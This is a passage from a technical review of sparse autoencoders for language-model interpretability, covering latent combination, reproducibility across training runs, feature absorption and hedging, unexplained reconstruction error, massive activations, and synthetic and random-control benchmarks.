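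The remaining latents in the larger dictionary mostly captured information that the smaller one already had, but not all of them came from splitting. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as though the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain why with an example of coloured shapes. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. Unlike absorption, combining latents in this way doesn't require one feature to imply the other.

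Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It represented each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents with an average of four out of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. The first-letter parts are what absorption would produce, since each latent's decoder direction includes the direction for its word's first letter.

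Given a latent's breakdown into meta-latents, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries often combine simpler ones, but weaker evidence that the simpler ones are the basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and its own sparsity constraint could make the meta-latents combinations too. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

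### Different training runs, different latents

The remaining property is uniqueness. Bricken and colleagues found near-identical Arabic latents in two separately trained models, but they had picked that latent for study. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared whole dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which builds on that method, reports that the comparison found substantially different latents.

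Two results that Ghosh and colleagues summarise make this look less alarming. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that do recur. For example, two dictionaries can span the same plane with different pairs of vectors, so the plane is reproducible even though the individual vectors are not.

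To study how reproducibility depends on the amount of training data, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

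| Latents shared with the 500-million dictionary | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Despite these differences, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost equally well. Ghosh and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions and scored how well the model still predicted the next token, on a scale where 1 means as well as with the original activations. On average, the SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored within 0.01 of those trained on the full data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latents.

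A looser standard of matching gives much higher figures. Even at 5 million activations, 67 per cent of the Gemma BatchTopK latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings. But such partners can respond to quite different things. In one ReLU pair with a similarity of around 0.5, one latent fired on medical words, especially about cancer, and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

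The table does not show how closely two full-data dictionaries would agree, because every comparison is with a single 500-million run. The figures may also overstate agreement between independent runs, because the runs compared may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

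More data did not reduce absorption either. In Gemma's ReLU dictionaries, the average absorption score was about 10 percentage points worse with 500 million activations than with 5 million. For BatchTopK, the differences were too uncertain to tell whether more data helped or hurt.

### Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

The best-known attempt to prevent absorption changes the loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest several dictionaries inside one another. The loss adds up the errors from reconstructing the activation with only the first m₁ latents, then with only the first m₂, which include the first m₁, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early latents therefore have to be generally useful, while the later ones can specialise.

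The spelling example shows why this discourages absorption when the S latent is in the inner dictionary and the "short" latent is only in the outer one. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the inner dictionary outputs zero for p + c, giving a squared error of 2. If it fires, the inner dictionary outputs p and the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the inner dictionary's squared error on each "short" token, which has to be weighed against the benefit of having fewer active latents.

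Bussmann and colleagues first tried this on artificial features arranged in a tree. The standard SAE's latents for general features stopped firing when more specific features were present, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. They also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent standard SAE had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a 1,000-latent version, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, they report that the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption and was better at finding and erasing particular concepts, but had slightly worse reconstruction and took somewhat longer to train.

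Ghosh and colleagues ran a separate check on Qwen3-8B, with about 65,000 latents and 500 million activations. With around 80 active latents per token, the absorption score was 12 per cent for BatchTopK and 2.6 per cent for its Matryoshka version. With around 160, the scores were 12.9 and 2.1 per cent. The Matryoshka SAEs preserved the model's predictions slightly less well (0.984 against 0.989 at the lower setting), and automatic labels for their latents scored a little lower (0.850 against 0.866). Each result comes from a single dictionary, but the Matryoshka version had much less absorption at both settings.

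*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a less visible problem. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, and the features are correlated, a latent can include part of a feature that has no latent of its own. This happens in the spelling example with q = 0.25 if the SAE has only one latent, uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder, and has no sparsity penalty. If the latent points exactly along p, the average squared error on S tokens is 0.25. The best direction contains about 0.3 parts of c for every part of p, which lowers the error to 0.17. The latent still fires on every S word, but its direction now includes some of the "short" feature.

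Chanin and colleagues trained such an SAE with q = 0.2 and found a ratio of about a quarter, close to the 0.24 that the same calculation gives. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the rarer feature occurs only when the latent is already firing. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Hedging also gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, so shrinking the dictionary to avoid absorption produces more hedging.

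To measure hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it had not reached zero at 65,536.

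The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs. In Ghosh and colleagues' Qwen3 dictionaries, the innermost level had about 2,000 latents, well inside the range where hedging was high on Gemma. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They got cleaner latents by adjusting each level's weight in the loss, but both problems remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels, so it does not settle whether there is one right set of features.

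Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption by changing the training text instead. They replaced 30 per cent of tokens with "..." before running the language model, to break up features that usually occur together. They tested this on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, using an absorption score where higher is better. For Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 90.8 to 94.6 at an L0 of 20 and from 97.4 to 98.8 at 40, but fell from 99.0 to 97.3 at 80 and from 99.2 to 99.0 at 160. For Pythia-160M, it rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points at all four settings. Explained variance changed by at most about one percentage point.

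These gains are modest, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't report how much their results vary across repeated runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. They also used small dictionaries, while absorption is worst in large ones. Masking can weaken associations that depend on context, but not the one between "short" and starting with S, which holds whatever the surrounding text.

### Whether a dictionary has to be unique to be useful

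Despite their findings, Leask and colleagues say that SAEs may still be useful tools, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This is reasonable for many purposes. Someone searching for passages about Einstein would prefer a single Einstein latent, while someone studying how a model represents nationality would prefer a separate latent for "German". If Gerasimov and colleagues are right that unstable latents carry little signal, the useful latents may also be the most likely to recur.

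The reply is less convincing when the claim is about the model itself. If one dictionary represents a step with a single "blue square" latent and another uses two latents, the number of parts in an explanation depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A latent that appears in only one training run may reflect that run more than the model. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks whenever researchers study individual latents, and claims about the model seem to need at least that.

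Absorption is a more serious problem than disagreement between dictionaries, because two different dictionaries can both be accurate, whereas a latent labelled "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short" has a misleading label. In principle, an analyst could collect all the latents that have absorbed part of a concept and read them together, but Chanin and colleagues found the absorbing latents by comparing them with a probe trained on labelled examples. An analyst with good enough labels to train such a probe for a concept like deception could use the probe itself as the detector. Without those labels, the analyst would have no comparable way to find the cases a latent misses.

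## The part of the activation that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

When absorption occurs, the missing information is still in the SAE's reconstruction, under another latent, but the reconstruction omits other information entirely. The difference x − x̂ between an activation and its reconstruction is the SAE's error, and researchers call the variance the SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter". Reading the latents does not reveal information that the model stores only in this error.

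### Why a small error can matter

Researchers measure the effect of the error by running the language model with x̂ in place of x and checking how much worse it predicts the next token. The squared error is a poor guide to this effect because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and later layers may depend heavily on a direction with little variance. Suppose that activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and that only the second encodes whether a noun is plural. An SAE that reproduces the first and drops the second explains 99 per cent of the variance, but the model can no longer predict whether "is" or "are" should follow the noun.

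Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. With the reconstruction in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE looks much better on a more common scale, where it scored 98.2 per cent. That scale sets the loss with the original activations at 100 per cent and the loss with all activations set to zero at 0.

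The two figures are compatible because the score compares the rise in loss with the much larger rise caused by zeroing the residual stream. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss after zeroing were 12, a score of 98.2 per cent would mean a loss of 2.18. That rise of 0.18 is small compared with 10, but language models improve slowly with compute, so removing it can take several times as much training.

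### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4. For a dictionary of m latents with k active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is about

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on m, so it acts as a floor. The formula gives these values:

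| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At 16 million latents, the floor already accounts for two-thirds of the error with 32 active latents and three-quarters with 128. The floor is an extrapolation from the shape of the curve, and nobody has observed it directly. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to work without a floor, because an SAE with enough latents can reconstruct anything, but including one made the formula fit much better.

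Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones are very hard to compress. To check this, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell in proportion to m^−0.04, so doubling the dictionary size m removed under 3 per cent of it. For GPT-2 activations with about as many dimensions, the exponent was −0.26, so each doubling removed about 16 per cent. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

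### Dividing the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B into linear and nonlinear parts. The error is x − x̂, where x is the original activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. For each SAE, they used 150,000 of about 247,000 activations to fit the matrix B that best predicts the error from x, and tested it on the rest. The prediction Bx is the linear error, and the remainder of the error is the nonlinear error.

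This split arises because different faults produce different kinds of error. Suppose an activation is 3p + 2u, where p and u are at right angles and the dictionary contains only p. The SAE returns 3p, so its error is 2u. A matrix that projects the activation onto u predicts this error exactly, however large the u component is. A feature missing from the dictionary therefore tends to produce linear error.

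Now suppose the dictionary does contain p, but its latent fires only above a threshold of 1. When p has a strength of 0.8, the latent stays off and the error is 0.8p. At a strength of 2, the latent fires and the error is zero. Multiplying the activation by a matrix can't produce an error that grows with p's strength and then vanishes, so at least part of this error is nonlinear.

The linear part of the error was larger than Engels and colleagues expected, explaining between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance depending on the SAE. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the linear and nonlinear parts were roughly equal. The size of the error was easier to predict. A linear probe on the activation explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. The linear part pointed in a quite different direction from the activation, so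 it was not just the shrinkage that some SAEs cause.

In the middle layers, which had the most SAEs to compare, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. The nonlinear error did decline somewhat in four other layers, but those had few SAEs to compare. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

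Engels and colleagues explain this by treating the error as a sum of three things: features missing from the dictionary, a dense component of the activation that no short list of directions can capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. They suggest that the linear error is mostly the first two and the nonlinear error is mostly the third.

To test this on activations whose makeup they knew, they used an SAE's reconstructions as the input. They removed latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimate of the dense component correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and their estimate of the introduced mistakes correlated with the output noise at 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise, so the interpretation depends on real features being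 arranged somewhat like SAE latents.

An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automatic labelling. These results support only a modest difference between the two parts, since an SAE could still explain 41 per cent of the variance in the supposedly unlearnable part. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error can't be treated as harmless noise.

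### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

An earlier finding suggested that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than their size would explain. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee in 2024 compared the effect of replacing activations with SAE reconstructions to the effect of random errors of the same length. The reconstructions harmed predictions more, several times more in some layers, and Gurnee called their errors pathological.

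Two follow-up studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, used as their comparison a shift along the difference between two real activations instead of a shift in a random direction, and the gap disappeared. A plausible reason is that a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions has little overlap with the directions the model uses, so it barely affects later layers. This result removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusual, but the errors can still be harmful, because a shift towards a different real activation can change what the model predicts.

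### Missing features, a weak encoder or the wrong shape

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) listed several possible reasons for the damage. Researchers might be training SAEs badly or allowing too few active latents. Part of the signal might be dense, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong.

Rare features that the dictionary has not learned explain the linear error well. Larger dictionaries reduce this error, and even the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained lacked latents for many rare concepts. Missing features would also explain why the size of the error is predictable. If the error is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that seldom occur together, a linear probe can estimate its squared length by adding a typical contribution from each feature. But missing features do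 not explain a nonlinear error that stays constant as the dictionary grows.

The SAE's simple encoder may be one reason part of the activation goes unexplained. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that builds the set of active latents step by step for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error barely changed. Gao and colleagues had tried a smaller change, keeping the encoder's choice of latents and optimising only their values, which also improved reconstruction and the model's predictions.

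A better encoder reduces the error a little but does not remove the persistent part. Gradient pursuit is a greedy search that can miss the best combination of latents. The dictionaries were also trained alongside the simple encoder, so a dictionary trained with a stronger one might do better. Nonlinear error declines at higher L0, which suggests that some of it comes from the limit on active latents, regardless of the encoder.

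Some of the unexplained part may also come from features that are not single directions. Language models appear to arrange some cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, around a circle. An SAE with eight evenly spaced directions and one latent active at a time would leave unexplained, on average, about 5 per cent of the squared length of a point on such a circle, and one with sixteen would leave 1.3 per cent. An SAE with only four latents, one for each direction along two axes, could reconstruct every point exactly by using two at a time, but its latents need not represent particular days. On a curved surface with d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring directions takes about 2ᵈ times as many latents, so the error can fall very slowly as latents are added.

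Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated how many dimensions the activations at each layer locally occupy and how sharply they curve. These estimates and two related measures were better than layer depth at predicting how fast each layer's reconstruction error fell as dictionary size increased. They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could vary separately. The dimension governed how fast the error fell, and the curvature governed how much error remained at the largest dictionary size.

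This is good evidence that curved shapes can produce an error floor, but weaker evidence that they cause the one in language models. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, so the estimated rate of improvement there rests on little more than two points. The few layers with enough sizes to estimate a floor did follow the predicted order. A dense component could also leave a floor, and none of these experiments distinguishes it from curvature in a real model. Missing features are the best-supported explanation for the error that larger dictionaries remove, but the cause of the remaining error is unsettled.

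### Massive activations

The size of the error also depends on what researchers count as variance. In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values, called massive activations, at a few tokens, often the first. The model uses them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention when no other token is especially relevant. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that massive activations can concentrate up to 99.9 per cent of a middle layer's variance in a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

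An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which makes its overall score look excellent. If PC1 carries a share w of the variance and its own error is negligible, then

share unexplained outside PC1 ≈ (overall share unexplained) / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the overall error figure understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. The SAE explains 99.96 per cent of the total variance but leaves 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

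Massive activations also distort judgements about which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The geometry explains why. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. Two latents that point 60 degrees to either side of v, one towards u and the other away from it, can reconstruct an activation av exactly if each has the value a, because their sideways parts cancel. Zeroing one leaves a sideways error of about 0.87a, which is huge when a is huge, while zeroing both leaves none. A latent can therefore look vital because it cancels another latent's sideways part.

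Any choice of u works equally well, as do many other angles, so different training runs can produce different sets of latents. TopK doesn't favor any of these sets. An L1 penalty, which later SAE designs dropped, favors a single latent along v because its value is only a, while the pair above has a total value of 2a. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in L0 or error.

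Their main remedy, which they call a bypass, leaves the sparsity rule alone. They compute PC1, subtract each activation's component along it, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before the model continues. They tested this on TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, and five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Unexplained overall, standard SAE | Unexplained outside PC1, standard → bypass | Rise in the model's loss, standard → bypass |
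|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% → 20.6% | 0.089 → 0.084 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Only Qwen showed large gains in accuracy. On tokens with massive activations, its standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions that overlapped with PC1, and the bypass freed them for other information. GPT-2's SAE did the same on such tokens, but its accuracy improved much less.

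Reproducibility improved more widely. In models whose most important latents had recurred less often across training runs than the average latent, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Excluding latents that overlap with PC1 from the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. But across the whole dictionary, the share of latents that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so the bypass does little to reduce the general disagreement between training runs.

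The ranking problem also depends partly on testing latents by zeroing them. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's active values with other values it normally takes, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even without the bypass. In the same test on Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5 per cent recurred without the bypass, compared with 95.5 per cent with it.

This distortion probably doesn't affect most of the earlier measurements of dark matter. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before encoding it, and Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the overall error in the typical SAE from the Gemma and Llama collections that Engels and colleagues used. The error outside PC1 was about twice the overall error in the newer Gemma Scope 2. It was almost 100 times the overall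 error in a collection for Qwen models, although that gap nearly vanished when they excluded tokens with extreme activations. Even with the bypass, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left 11 to 28 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

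## Tests with known answers and with random controls

A language model learns its features in training, and no list of them exists to compare a dictionary with. A researcher can check whether a latent fires on Arabic text, but cannot count how many of the model's features a dictionary has found, or easily tell a feature of the model from a pattern in the data. Researchers can instead generate artificial activations from features they have chosen, so that the right answers are known. They can also use real text but randomise part of the SAE or the language model, and see whether the scores fall.

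### Recovering features from artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on the activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, and looked for true features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one latent's decoder direction.

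When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance here, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

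An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right directions, because a large dictionary in a low-dimensional space always contains directions partly aligned with any given activation. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given activation, which accounts for an eighth of the activation's squared length. Twenty well-chosen directions of these can together account for most of the squared length.

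The recovery figures weight every feature equally, however rare. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, and at the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences. Such a dictionary could describe much of an ordinary activation but would not help someone looking for a rare feature.

Korznikov and colleagues note that their features occur independently, and argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. But their test is harder than it needs to be in another respect, because a simple encoder could not reliably identify the active features even with the perfect dictionary. If every active feature has a strength of 1, the dot product of the activation with an absent feature's direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. Around 40 of the 3,180 absent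 features will therefore have a dot product above 1, the average for an active feature.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The same rough calculation gives fewer than one false reading above 1 per activation. The features are harder in other ways, because some tend to occur together and most belong to trees. In a tree, a specific feature can occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and this dependence produces absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

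None of the five designs tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They improved reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. A more powerful encoder may therefore lower reconstruction error without making the dictionary more accurate.

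Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Its features are built as linear directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Even a design that passes could fail on a real model whose features are curved or dense.

Two groups have ranked the designs differently, even though the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark with a target L0 of 100. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka ahead of BatchTopK. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, so some of the failures may come from how a particular SAE was trained rather than from its design.

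### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues next trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Alongside each one they trained three handicapped versions as controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, so only the encoder can learn which inputs activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
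- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's rows are random and never change, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The random controls were compared with fully trained SAEs on explained variance and three other measures. The interpretability score measures how accurately a latent's label predicts which passages activate it. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from other text, then tests a classifier that uses only that latent. Guessing would score 0.5.

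The third measure, causal editing, uses a test called RAVEL. The model reads a sentence about Paris, and the researchers replace some of the latent values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

The best control came close to the trained SAE on all three: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different controls. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

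| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In this layer, the trained SAE has a clear lead when the control randomises the part that the measure depends on. Labels and probes depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder alone determines. Both frozen-decoder controls leave the encoder free to learn, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for these two measures. It scored 0.64 on probing, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE's average was 0.90. Causal editing acts on the model through the decoder, and the fully frozen decoder scored 0.55 on this measure.

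A good probing score is not evidence of learning if a random encoder can score 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

In a repeat of the comparison on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, and nearly all the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52. These similar scores are weak evidence about either the trained SAEs or the controls, because an edit that does nothing leaves the other attributes intact and so can score close to 0.5. One control on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing.

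### Whether the soft-frozen decoder is a fair control

The soft-frozen decoder is the only control that matches trained SAEs on causal editing in layer 12, so the strength of that result depends on how random the decoder is. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions can align with true features only by chance. They calculate that, in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

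This calculation rules out an exact match but leaves room for a partial one. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space this large, nearly every feature is almost at right angles to r, so training can point u at whichever feature it likes. The latent then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, almost 30 times the typical value for two random directions. Much weaker alignment can affect a model's output. The "short" latent that had absorbed "starts with S" had a similarity of only 0.12 with the spelling direction.

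Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The table adds the size of the part that remains free to learn, which is √(1 − τ²) for a limit of τ:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Free part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

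Korznikov and colleagues stress how little probing and editing change between 0.80 and 0.95. But the editing score drops much further once the directions cannot move at all, which suggests that the small learned part was doing much of the work. (The frozen row uses the same kind of random start as the others, which is why it differs slightly from the frozen decoder in the earlier table.)

The soft-frozen decoder is a poor stand-in for an SAE that has learned nothing. But it shows that high scores don't require accurate directions, because a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature would count as a miss in the synthetic test. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit on how far the decoder's directions could move after noticing that most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions had barely moved 5 per cent of the way through training. By then, the SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance,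 compared with 86 per cent at the end.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs normally on randomised language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they redrew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output, and randomised the rest. A third version used Pythia's weights from before training. As a low baseline, they replaced the trained model's embeddings with fresh random vectors, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

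They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a model uses the label to judge which excerpts have the right tokens marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the floor was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier check by Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

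A random network can produce readable latents because the text it processes still has structure. Suppose an input is x = Dz, a sum of a few directions from D with strengths z. A random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same number of directions with the same strengths. A word that had its own direction at the input still has one afterwards, and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

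They then measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later latents represented more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth, so the latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens. The label score doesn't capture this difference, because a label like "fires on the word 'nature'" is easy to get right.

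Replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE …*, made much the same point. The thread's title compares the news to the "dead salmon" study that cast doubt on brain imaging. One commenter noted that all the random-model latents they had seen in the appendix were single-token. Another blamed the result on flawed evaluation methods and offered to "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are much worse. Bricken and colleagues had found many single-token latents in their random model and could make little sense of the rest.

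Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from the trained networks. They suggest that trained and random networks may be easier to tell apart in chess because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the input in the way that most words are.

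### The SAEBench measures and how reliable they are

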